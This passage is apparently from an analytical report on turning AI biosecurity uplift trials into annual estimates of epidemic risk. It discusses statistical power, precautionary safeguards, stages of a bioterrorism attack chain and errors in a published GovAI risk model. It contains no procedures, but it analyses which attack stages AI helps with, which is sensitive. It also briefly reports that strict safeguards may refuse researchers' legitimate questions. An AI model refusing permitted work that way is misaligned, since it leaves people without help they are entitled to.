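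A composite can also hide opposite effects. If AI doubled success at one task and halved it at another, and the tasks were independent, the composite would show no uplift. If a later AI model no longer reduced success at the second task but was otherwise the same, the composite success rate would double, and a modeller who had seen only the composite would have had no warning.

The Bayesian model eases this shortage by pooling data from the tasks. Participants completed the core sequence only nine times but succeeded about 280 times across the five separate tasks. As a result, the top of the range for the core sequence is about 3.4 times the bottom, compared with 11 times when the estimate uses the core sequence alone. Hong and colleagues fitted three other versions of the model, which gave broadly similar overall estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

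This precision depends on the assumption that the tasks are alike. Nearly four in five of the successes came from liquid handling and cell culture, the two easiest tasks, so the model's estimate of AI's effect on hard tasks is based partly on its effect on easy ones. Five tasks are also too few to measure how much the effect varies between tasks, so the result depends partly on the model's starting assumptions. The estimate of 1.42 for a "typical" task applies to tasks similar to these five, and the trial doesn't show that the hardest stage of a real attack is similar to them.

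A risk model that gives each task its own stage would count AI's help with cell culture twice if it used the relative uplifts of 1.25 for cell culture and 1.54 for virus production. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so the 1.54 already includes that help. Among those who had passed cell culture, 14 of 53 people with AI produced the virus, compared with 9 of 42 without it, a ratio of 1.23. Random assignment does not protect this comparison, however, because the people who passed cell culture with AI may differ in skill from those who passed without it.

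### Whether significance is the right test

OpenAI argued in its 2024 study of written answers that a developer should not rely on statistical significance alone to decide whether a model is dangerous. Statisticians designed many of their methods to prevent false positives, in which researchers report an effect that isn't real. In safety testing, a false negative may do much more harm, because the developer releases a dangerous model believing it is safe.

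Correcting for multiple comparisons makes false negatives even more likely. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of participants, for a total of 50 comparisons. A standard correction for 50 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, which groups of 25 people will rarely reach unless the effect is very large. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and needed no correction. This is a reason to choose one main outcome in advance, but it is weaker as evidence of uplift, because researchers who are free to pick an outcome after seeing the data can often find a significant one.

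Peppin and colleagues instead interpreted the early null results as evidence that language models did not meaningfully increase risk. OpenAI's argument is a good answer to that interpretation.

But OpenAI's argument can be taken too far. If a modeller treats every null result as evidence of a danger the trial was too small to detect, no result can lower the estimate, and there is no point in running trials. If a significant result would raise the estimate, a null result has to lower it, by an amount that depends on the trial's power. Suppose a modeller thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds of success and that it does nothing. The table gives the probability of a doubling after a null result, assuming the trial has a 5% chance of a false positive.

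| Power to detect the doubling | Probability before the trial | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 50% | 40% |
| 73% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |

So the stronger the trial, the more reassuring a null result is. A co-author on the Active Site trial, writing for METR, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, which is a reasonable response to a trial of this size.

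OpenAI's concern that missing a dangerous model is worse than adding unnecessary safeguards belongs in the decision about safeguards. If it is ten times as bad, a developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. Suppose "dangerous" means that AI at least doubles the success rate. The modeller who gave equal weight to the four sizes of uplift put the probability of danger at 6% if the control rate was known and 19% if it was not. Although the p-value of 0.759 does not show it, the decision depends on how well the trial measured the success rate of people without AI, because the developer should add safeguards at 19% but not at 6%.

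### Results that age

Even a precise null result applies only to the models in the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), details SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the Active Site transcripts and shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. It focuses on the computer-based part of the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them.

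Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials. They found that 27 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original coding had made hands-on skill appear to be the obstacle, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct materials. Many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct.

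They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Suppose a newer model had led all 60 people to a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, and relative uplift for cloning would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices in 2025 may also have been better in the laboratory, but correcting one kind of wrong advice could still move cloning from the trial's worst result for AI to one of its best.

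If a model helps novices in one trial, its successors will probably help at least as much unless the developer adds safeguards, so a positive result sets a rough minimum for later models. A null result doesn't limit how much later models might help, so a modeller who uses an old one should extend the range mainly upwards. If uplift might have doubled since the Active Site trial, the Bayesian range of 0.69 to 2.35 becomes 0.69 to 4.7. In the example chain, the shortest average interval between attacks falls from 106 years to 53. The factor of two doesn't come from any trial, so the modeller has to state that it is an assumption. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

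Tests of models working alone can provide some evidence between trials. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, by Turner (2026), describes one in which OpenAI's model had to carry out as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it could. Such a test can show that a model has overcome a weakness that held back participants in an earlier trial, but not how much a novice would gain, because it has no human participants or control group.

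Repeated trials would be better evidence, especially if researchers kept the tasks the same, because a modeller could then combine control groups from several trials to reduce uncertainty about the control rate. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about the problems of randomised trials of AI, and lists standard task libraries and versioned testing systems among the emerging solutions. The METR article suggests that researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models come out.

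That article limits its main proposal, a trial about every six months, to models whose release is reasonably reversible. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs only on the developer's own service, the developer can tighten the safeguards. Once anyone can download a model, a result six months later comes too late to change what attackers can do with the model.

### Precautionary rules

Because developers have to choose safeguards before the evidence is complete, some now add them as a precaution when they cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. In 2026, Anthropic treated Claude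 Mythos 5 and 5.1 as able to help people who have basic technical training make known weapons.

A precautionary rule reverses the burden of proof. Under a significance test, a model causes concern only if the lower end of the interval for uplift is above 1, whereas a developer following a precautionary rule can set that concern aside only if the upper end is below the smallest uplift that would justify safeguards. In the Active Site trial, the upper end for the core tasks was 2.62, so a developer could have ruled out a tripling of success for the novices and models tested, but not a doubling.

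The two rules also give developers opposite incentives about trial size. A small trial rarely finds a significant difference, so a developer who needs only a null result has no reason to run a large one. A developer who has to rule out a doubling needs a precise estimate. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded with or without it, a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

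Precaution has drawbacks, as OpenAI's recent experience with cyber security shows. In September 2026 the company's Astra model became its first to trigger the toughest safeguards in its safety policy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* quotes an OpenAI vice-president as saying that the extra measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring also requires about 20% more computing. In biology, the burden would fall partly on researchers whose legitimate questions a model refuses to answer.

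The METR article recommends separating the decision to develop safeguards from the decision to rely on them. Filters for biological questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to find uplift may have to delay a release or go ahead without protection. Deploying the filters early also gives the company time to find their weaknesses and adjust them to block fewer harmless questions. The article advises companies to consider in advance which results would make safeguards necessary.

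A precautionary classification is not an estimate of uplift, because "We cannot rule it out" is compatible with both a 5% and a 60% chance of serious uplift. Companies also change their rules, so the same label may mean something different a year later. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The label describes the model without its safeguards, so it may overstate what attackers can achieve.

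A modeller also should not build precaution into every input. Entering the upper limit of 2.35 at each of three stages multiplies the total by 13. If the uncertainties are independent, that is more than twice the upper limit for the three stages combined, which is about 6. An official who then adds a safety margin allows for the same uncertainty twice, without knowing how much extra caution this adds. If the modeller enters the whole range at each stage, the official can see how likely the high totals are and decide how much caution they justify.

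## Stages that no uplift trial measures

A risk model needs a probability for every stage of an attack chain, but researchers have tested AI's effect on only a few stages. The table divides the chain into six stages and shows how fully each kind of study covers them. "By proxy" means that people write or answer questions about a stage without carrying it out.

| Stage | Trials that score written plans | Knowledge tests | Laboratory trials | Other evidence modellers use |
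|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Past plots, surveys of beliefs, expert estimates |
| Planning | Directly | By proxy | Not at all | Expert estimates |
| Acquisition | By proxy | Not at all | Not at all | Terrorism databases, expert estimates |
| Production | By proxy | By proxy | Directly, in part | Expert estimates |
| Release | By proxy | Not at all | Not at all | Past attacks, error rates from other fields |
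| Avoiding detection | By proxy | Not at all | Not at all | Past plots, error rates from other fields |

Laboratory trials cover only part of production because participants work with harmless material and don't have to set up a laboratory.

Most of these gaps will probably remain. Nobody can measure intent in volunteers who are following a researcher's instructions, and a realistic trial of release would itself be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and face legal and ethical limits. Existing evaluations tend to test one AI tool at a time, while an attacker might combine several, so it is unclear whether these evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

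Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they matched seven kinds of biological evaluation to the stages of an attack. None of the seven was specific to delivery, their term for release, and none covered avoiding detection.

Modellers can't use the uplift measured at one stage as the estimate for a neighbouring stage that no trial has measured. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. For unmeasured stages, modellers therefore rely on historical cases, analogies with other activities and expert judgement.

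### Operational success

Righetti's model groups acquisition, release and avoiding detection into one parameter, operational success. This is the chance that someone who could make a virus in a working laboratory would also manage everything else an attack requires. Nobody has measured it, so Righetti estimates it from reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to suggest a rate. The table gives the main estimates and whether Righetti expects each to be too high or too low.

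| Evidence | Success rate | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 263 of 581 (45%) | Could go either way |
| The same, individuals only | 21 of 82 (26%) | Could go either way |
| The same, biological agents only | 26 of 130 (20%) | Could go either way |
| The same, individuals seeking biological agents | 10 of 48 (21%) | Could go either way |
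| Terrorists interested in biological weapons in the 20th century who acquired them | 8 of 14 (57%) | Too high |
| Model of four error-prone steps | 24% | Not stated |
| Terrorist attacks that killed anyone | 25% in Europe, 11% in the US | Too low |
| Plots against US presidents that injured the target | 2 of 32 (6%) | Too low |
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 18 of 23 (78%) | Too high |
| Survey about one acquisition task | 1–10% of science graduates | Too low |

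The 581 attempts come from a database kept by START, a research consortium that studies terrorism. Only 48 of them involved individuals seeking biological agents, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of those 48 runs from about 12% to 34%. This interval covers only chance variation, and the way START defines and collects cases adds further uncertainty.

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, explains the categories in charts based on START's data. A plot or pursuit ranges from a group discussing such a weapon to a failed attempt to acquire one. Possession means acquiring the agent without using it, and an attack means using it. A success in Righetti's figures is therefore an acquisition, which may not have harmed anyone.

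Counting discussion as an attempt makes the success rate too low. If half of the 48 individuals never went beyond talking, 10 of the 24 who tried succeeded, or 42%. But failures are less likely than successes to become public, which makes the rate too high. If one failure went unrecorded for each one in the database, the true figure would be 10 of 86, or 12%. START's public search tool, the *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, shows only some of the recorded variables, so a modeller who wants to separate talk from serious attempts may have to request the full database.

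The cases may also differ from the attacks in the risk model. Righetti notes that many of the attempts involved closely monitored substances, which may be harder to obtain than general biological equipment. START keeps crimes without a terrorist motive in a separate database, but a lone attacker might act for purely personal reasons. If some attempts failed because the attackers could not make the agent, a modeller who has already entered a laboratory success rate would count that obstacle twice.

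Righetti's error model treats operational success as four independent steps and gives each a 30% chance of failure, the rate that a standard method for assessing human error assigns to new and complex tasks. The chance of completing all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, which Righetti rounds to 25%.

This is close to the 21% from the database, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure. The database rate covers only the stages up to acquisition, while the error model includes release. If release also had a 70% chance of success, the database rate would fall to 15%. The error model's result also depends heavily on its structure. Dividing the same work into six steps would give 12%, and allowing one independent retry at each of the four steps would give 69%.

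The heists and the presidential plots are meant to set upper and lower limits on the operational success rate. Righetti assumes that thieves in the recorded heists had more resources than a lone attacker, and that the security around a president is at least as hard to overcome as the obstacles in a biological attack. Even if both assumptions are right, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 78%, and the choice of rate within that range could change the estimated number of attacks thirteenfold.

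Researchers can ask experts about the exact event of interest, which historical data rarely match. Righetti used a survey in which 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated how likely science graduates were to complete one acquisition task. Righetti treats the estimates as too low because they apply to all science graduates, including the large majority who would have failed in the laboratory. But completing one acquisition task is also easier than achieving full operational success, which biases the estimates upward. A large cluster of specialists gave figures much higher than the median, and some of them cited unpublished tests.

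Anterola and colleagues say that no published biological elicitation yet combines stage-by-stage coverage of the whole chain, an explicit baseline without AI, and validation by experts across companies. RAND's planning study, for example, had a baseline group but scored each plan as a whole. A consortium led by FAR.AI is working on the problem.

Other analysts use words instead of numbers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) assesses an AI model for protein design against a seven-step chain that begins with intent. It rates the chance that the model makes each step easier as "likely", "a realistic possibility" or "unlikely", and concludes that four steps could become easier. Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but a modeller cannot multiply them. A step can also become easier without becoming much more likely to succeed.

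### Intent

Estimates of intent are even less certain. Righetti counts people as having intent if, in a given year, they put at least a month of serious effort into causing an epidemic. The table shows some of the estimates in the study's appendix, from highest to lowest.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate per person per year | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 1 in 3 million | Too high |
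| Survey answers about people without expertise | 1 in 10 million | Too high |
| US mass shootings | 1 in 12 million | Too high |
| Recorded attempts to obtain biological agents | 1 in 100 million | Roughly balanced |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | 1 in 400 million | Roughly balanced |
| Extreme beliefs and how often people act on them | 1 in 2.1 billion | Too low |

The highest estimate is 700 times the lowest. The three that Righetti does not consider too high still differ by a factor of about 20.

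Righetti gets the figure of 1 in 100 million by taking 13 recorded cases over 30 years, assuming that half involved science graduates, and dividing by the roughly 21 million graduates who might have the means. The estimate is biased upward because most of the people in these cases probably did not want an epidemic, and downward because many plots never become public. For one toxin, public records show about 0.3 US incidents a year, but some specialists told Righetti they believed the true number was above ten.

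The belief-based estimate multiplies the number of people who might hold a relevant extreme belief by the rate at which people act violently on other extreme beliefs. It leaves out attackers with no ideology, and it relies partly on the sizes of online communities, where many members may not be serious. Two survey respondents gave answers that implied a rate of 1 in 1,000, which suggests they misunderstood the question.

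A long-run average may also be wrong for any particular year because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadi attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

Righetti's main text and appendix give different values for some of these rates. The main text puts presidential plots at 32 per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year), which is 32 times the rate in the appendix. An average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years gives about 14 billion person-years, which supports the appendix's rate. The appendix's overall rate is 1 in a billion, while the full model uses about 1 in 33 million for science graduates. The model multiplies the rate of intent by the rest of the chain, so using the appendix's overall rate would cut the estimated number of attacks by science graduates about thirtyfold.

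If AI leaves intent unchanged, this uncertainty cancels out of relative uplift. But AI could encourage people to attempt an attack by making them expect to succeed or, as Righetti suggests, by making bioterrorism more prominent in their minds. An uplift trial would not detect either effect.

### Dependence between stages

People who succeed at one stage are more likely than average to succeed at others, because skill, money and persistence help at every stage. The Active Site trial showed this pattern among laboratory tasks, and the pattern probably extends to the stages outside the laboratory.

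Suppose that 2% of actors are skilled and 98% are not, and that within each group, laboratory success and operational success are independent. The two groups have the following chances of success.

| | Share of actors | Laboratory success | Operational success | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 2% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Unskilled | 98% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| All actors | 100% | 1.49% | 11% | 0.649% |

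Multiplying the two averages gives 1.49% × 11%, or 0.164%. The true joint probability is 0.649%, about four times as high. Skilled actors make up 2% of the population but two-thirds of those who succeed in the laboratory, so 44% of the people who pass the laboratory stage also succeed at the operational stage, compared with 11% of the whole population.

The chain formula requires the conditional figure, 44%, but most evidence describes people in general. Righetti's reference classes suggested that about 20% of novices would succeed operationally, but reviewers of an early draft pointed out that novices able to make a virus would be unusually capable. Righetti therefore used judgement to raise the estimate. The text gives the new figure as 50%, but the accompanying table gives 26%.

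The right adjustment depends on why people succeed in the laboratory. If success there were pure luck, the people who succeeded would be no more capable than the rest, and Righetti notes that no adjustment would be needed. But success seems to depend partly on persistence. The survey's median answers implied that only about 15% of would-be attackers would keep going for six months, and that this group would account for about 85% of science graduates' successes in the laboratory. People that persistent would probably also cope better with setbacks outside the laboratory.

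Dependence also changes how much the uplift measured in a laboratory trial raises the chance of completing the whole chain. Suppose AI raises unskilled actors' laboratory success from 0.5% to 5% and changes nothing else in the example. Average laboratory success rises from 1.49% to 5.9%, a relative uplift of 4. The chance of completing both stages rises only from 0.649% to 1.09%, a relative uplift of 1.7, because the additional people who pass the laboratory stage are unskilled and most of them fail later.

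Operational success among those who pass the laboratory stage falls from 44% to 18% in this case. Keeping it at 44% would give a joint probability of 2.6%, more than twice the true figure, while using the population average of 11% would give 0.65%, which is too low. The correct operational success rate differs with and without AI, even though AI has not changed any individual's chance of operational success.

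The best remedy is to model groups separately and add up the results. Righetti divides actors by education, and Anterola and colleagues recommend estimating every stage probability separately for each tier of actors, from novices to state programmes. This accounts for differences between groups but not within them. Science graduates vary widely in skill and persistence, so the 2% and 98% in the example could both describe people with the same degree. Anterola and colleagues say it remains unresolved whether probabilities for each tier capture enough of the dependence.

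Trials could provide some of the missing information if researchers published each participant's results across all tasks. Modellers could then estimate how strongly success at one task predicts success at another, and whether AI weakens that link. They would still have to assume that the pattern extends to stages outside the laboratory.

### Do physical stages limit AI's effect?

Anterola and colleagues argue that the stages of an attack that AI doesn't help with limit how much its help with other stages can raise the overall probability of an attack. In their six-stage chain, information is the main barrier when attackers form a plan, while later stages depend more on physical resources and tacit knowledge. The overall probability can't be higher than the probability of completing the hardest stage, so it may stay low even with very large uplift at the informational stages.

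Relative uplift can still be large, as in Olvera's seven-step example. Suppose the informational stages together have a 20% chance of success and the physical stages together have a 0.5% chance, so the whole chain has a 0.1% chance. If AI made the informational stages certain to succeed, the total would rise to 0.5%. The chance per attempt would still be small, but five times as many attempts would succeed.

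The argument is less reassuring if people manage the informational stages poorly without AI, because perfect information can then add more. If their chance of completing those stages is 2%, perfect information could raise the total probability fiftyfold. Anterola and colleagues note that some tests of early planning have saturated, but those tests measure the models' knowledge, not how well people would manage without them.

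Anterola and colleagues also qualify the argument themselves, saying that biological design tools and laboratory automation may turn physical barriers into informational ones, which AI can help with. They cite systems that plan experiments, and others that link AI to robots or smart glasses to assist with laboratory work in real time. None of these systems has demonstrated a complete attack, but they conclude that the barriers are eroding faster than a fixed chain implies, and that modellers should treat the limit as a temporary assumption and monitor it.

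Suppose automation in the example also raised the chance of completing the physical stages from 0.5% to 2%. With the informational stages certain to succeed, the whole chain would have a 2% chance of success, twenty times the original figure. Because the two kinds of help multiply, a model that held the physical stages at 0.5% would underestimate this chance by three-quarters.

Their other qualification is that attackers may have several ways to complete acquisition or delivery. If a stage has three independent routes that each succeed 2% of the time, at least one will work 5.9% of the time. Entering 2% for the stage would make it look almost three times as hard as it is and make the limit on the whole chain too low by the same factor. If one weakness would defeat all three routes, the true figure would be closer to 2%.

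Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for modellers to check either qualification against real cases. Anterola and colleagues describe the probabilities at each stage as structured expert opinion that cannot be validated against a record of outcomes.

They still sketch a common threshold that AI companies could use. It would apply when a Monte Carlo simulation put relative uplift for the whole chain above a preset level, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the results. The uplift would have to come mainly from the physical and tacit-knowledge stages, so high scores on knowledge tests alone could not trigger the threshold. This requirement would also exclude the fivefold increase in the example, which came entirely from better information. Nobody can apply the threshold yet, because experts have not produced the uplift estimates it requires for those stages.

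## A full conversion from trial result to annual risk

In a 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, Righetti assigns a number to every stage of an attack, including those that no trial measures. These numbers make it possible to convert the findings of two studies into an annual probability of an epidemic and an expected number of deaths. Both findings are hypothetical. Righetti chose them as examples of results that would suggest an AI system had lowered a serious barrier to an attack.

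The model covers only epidemics that lone actors cause deliberately. "Lone actors" includes groups of up to five people, if no state or terrorist organisation directs them. An epidemic here means an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Because the model leaves out larger groups, governments and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, Righetti suggests reading its results as a lower limit on total biological risk. Lone actors are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has more room to raise their chances.

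### The six parameters

The model multiplies six parameters to get expected deaths per year.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Actors | People with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment |
| Laboratory success | Share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with no police interference |
| Operational success | Share of those who could also manage everything else an attack requires |
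| Radicalisation | Share who, in a given year, put at least a month of effort into causing an epidemic |
| Escalation | Chance that a release grows into an epidemic |
| Deaths | Number of people an epidemic would kill |

The first three parameters give the number of people able to carry out an attack. Multiplying that number by the next two parameters gives the annual probability of an epidemic. Radicalisation corresponds to the attempt rate in the general chain formula.

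Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for three groups: biologists with doctorates that involved laboratory work, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else. The number of actors is the best supported of these parameters. For science graduates, Righetti starts with about 435,000 US degrees a year and multiplies by 25 years of past graduates, a number already reduced to account for smaller classes and faded skills. About 60% of them could afford the equipment, and a factor of 3.5 scales the figure to the world. The result is about 23 million, and Righetti uses 20 million in the model.

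The evidence on laboratory success is much weaker. In 2024, Rose and colleagues asked twelve experts, who gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. A survey of specialists and superforecasters implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biologists with doctorates. As a check, Righetti used error rates from other kinds of work. If the task consists of 100 actions and an expert gets each one wrong 2% of the time, the chance of getting all of them right is 13%. With an error rate of 8%, a novice's chance is about 0.02%. The final estimates are 20% for biologists with doctorates (90% range 5–50%) and 1% for science graduates (0.1–4%).

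Righetti estimates the escalation parameter by multiplying three judgements of 40%, 50% and 80%, then rounding the result from 16% up to 20%. The rounding alone raises every risk estimate by a quarter. Much of the evidence for this parameter comes from private conversations with experts, and Righetti gives few details because the subject is sensitive. The figure of 2.5 million deaths comes from records of natural pandemics.

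### Perseverance and laboratory success

People who keep trying for a year are more likely to succeed than people who give up after three months. Perseverance therefore helps determine laboratory success, though it is not one of the six parameters. Righetti assumes that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The assumption fits past terrorist plots and the survey reasonably well, and Righetti also compared it with how long people keep to diets and New Year's resolutions. The true share remaining after each doubling could be from 35% to 70%.

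Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) describe the survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Its median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. The table combines these answers with the assumed drop-out rate.

| Effort before giving up | Share of would-be attackers | Chance of success | Contribution to the total |
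|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | Taken as 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

The total matches the 1% in the model. More than half of it comes from the 8% of people who would continue for at least a year.

Righetti concludes that an AI system would have to help people who give up within three to six months, because there are so many more of them, and that this would take a very capable system. If AI let everyone get as far in one month as they now get in twelve, their chance of success would be about 7% on the survey's figures. To reach the 11% in the hypothetical trial, AI would also have to help people past problems that a year of effort does not solve.

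### The two hypothetical results

The first hypothetical result comes from a wet-lab trial with 100 science graduates in early 2026. They have three months, $100,000 and access to a basic laboratory to make a virus of a specified difficulty from scratch, and they must buy their own supplies. One group uses the best available AI systems, in versions that do not refuse dangerous questions. The control group has the internet and AI systems roughly as good as the best of 2023, so its success rate already includes any help from older chatbots. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the new systems, for example 11% compared with 1%.

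A single trial of this size would often miss such an effect. With 50 people in each group and true success rates of 1% and 11%, researchers would expect an average of 0.5 successes without the new systems and 5.5 with them. An exact test would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Righetti reasonably asks readers to assume that a second group of researchers has replicated the finding.

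The second result comes from a planning study in which science graduates with AI have two weeks to write a plan for causing an epidemic. A panel of judges gives the plans an average of 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's red-team study, about twice what RAND's internet-only teams scored.

### The baseline and the scenario

The table gives the model's inputs without these results (the baseline) and with both of them (the scenario). The last row is the product of the inputs in each column.

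| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalisation, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

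In the baseline, 1% of the 20 million science graduates, or 200,000 people, could make the virus, and 26% of those, or 52,000, could also carry out the rest of an attack. At a rate of 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.00156 attempts a year. One in five attempts would escalate, so the annual probability is 0.031%.

The combined annual risk from the three groups is 0.16% in the baseline and 1.14% in the scenario. Righetti's figures are slightly lower, 0.15% and 1.05%, because they come from 100,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation. Either way, the risk rises about sevenfold, from one epidemic every 600 or 700 years to one every 90 or so.

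Biologists with doctorates make up less than 0.1% of the actors but account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, because in the model they are more capable than science graduates and ten times as likely to try. Their laboratory success rate only doubles in the scenario, which limits the overall increase in risk. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but most of the additional people belong to groups with low rates of radicalisation.

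The sevenfold increase therefore depends on how much more likely biologists with doctorates are to try than science graduates, which has nothing to do with AI. If both groups were equally likely to try, the baseline would be 0.05% and the scenario 0.92%, a seventeenfold increase. The absolute increase would fall only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.86 percentage points.

### How much of the increase comes from the trial

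The scenario changes several inputs at once, and only one of those changes comes from the hypothetical laboratory trial. The table applies the changes one group at a time, using the rounded inputs.

| Change | Annual probability | Added by this change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | – | Baseline |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 0.31 points | Trial result |
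| Laboratory success doubles for biologists with doctorates and rises tenfold for everyone else | 0.69% | 0.21 points | Judgement |
| Science graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try | 1.14% | 0.45 points | Judgement |

By this count, the trial supports about a third of the increase. The rest comes from assumptions about people who did not take part and about motives the trial could not measure. Righetti reasons that AI good enough to help science graduates would probably also help biologists, though by less, and that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Both assumptions are plausible, but the sizes of the changes are guesses, and Righetti's note on them does not explain the tenfold rise for everyone else.

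Each change's share of the increase depends on the order in which the changes are applied, because they multiply. Doubling the number of attempts adds 0.45 points when it comes last, but would add only 0.04 if it came first, because few of the additional attempts would succeed. If the trial result came last, it would add 0.62 points, about two-thirds of the increase. The trial is therefore responsible for between a third and two-thirds of the increase, and much of the increase can't be attributed to any single change.

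Righetti stresses these interactions. In the report's tests, raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their radicalisation rate to one per million left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both together brought expected deaths above 100,000.

Even the step that relies on the trial may be too large. Paid participants would mostly stay for the full three months, while Righetti assumes that only 32% of would-be attackers would last that long. Entering 11% for science graduates treats everyone who makes a month's effort as if they had stayed for all three. Suppose instead that AI adds 10 percentage points to the success rate of each group that continues for at least three months, and doesn't help people who stop sooner. Laboratory success then rises from about 1% to 4.2%, and the first step in the table raises the risk to 0.26%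 instead of 0.47%. That estimate is probably too low, since some people would succeed within three months and AI might encourage others to continue. But a modeller who uses the trial's result should also say how long real attackers would persist.

### Why the planning result changes nothing

The planning study seems to concern operational success, and Righetti lists it under that parameter. But operational success is the same in the scenario as in the baseline, at 67% for biologists with doctorates and 26% for the other two groups.

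Righetti's explanation is that two effects roughly cancel out. AI lets less capable people pass the laboratory stage, which lowers the average rate of operational success, but help with planning raises it again.

This is a sensible way to handle dependence between stages, but no calculation supports the assumption that the two effects are equal. It also makes it hard to see how much the planning result matters. Without AI help in planning, operational success for the two less educated groups might fall to about 20%, Righetti's estimate for novices in general. The risk in the scenario would then be 0.93% instead of 1.14%, so the planning result would account for about 0.2 percentage points.

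RAND's scale has no success rates for its scores, so a modeller can't tell from a score of 7 which way the balance tips. The modeller would be just as unsure what number to enter if the average were higher, or if it were 5.

### Inconsistent figures

Anyone reusing the model has to choose among three values for operational success. The value is 50% in the main text, 26% in the detailed tables, and 33% in the executive summary. The table below applies each value to science graduates and to everyone else.

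| Operational success | Baseline | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.16% | 1.14% |
| 33% | 0.17% | 1.38% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 1.96% |

The choice hardly affects the baseline, where biologists with doctorates dominate, but it changes the scenario by a factor of up to 1.7. Using 26% comes closest to the published results.

The results tables also mislabel this row as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", when the numbers are success rates. A reader who took the label literally would calculate a baseline of 0.18%, which looks right, and a scenario of 2.7%, which is more than twice the published figure. The mistake shows in the number of people able to carry out an attack, which would be about 306,000 today instead of the report's 89,000.

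Other discrepancies matter less. Laboratory success for everyone else is 0.05% in one table and 0.1% in another. The conclusion attributes 14,000 annual deaths to AI, but that is the scenario's total, and the increase from AI is 12,000. Righetti's summary on GovAI's website gives a rise in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion in damages, while the report gives a rise from 0.15% to about 1%, 12,000 additional deaths and $100 billion in damages.

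None of this undermines the method, and readers can find the errors only because Righetti published the inputs and an interactive version of the model. But anyone who quotes a figure should say which version it comes from.

### Wide ranges and expected deaths

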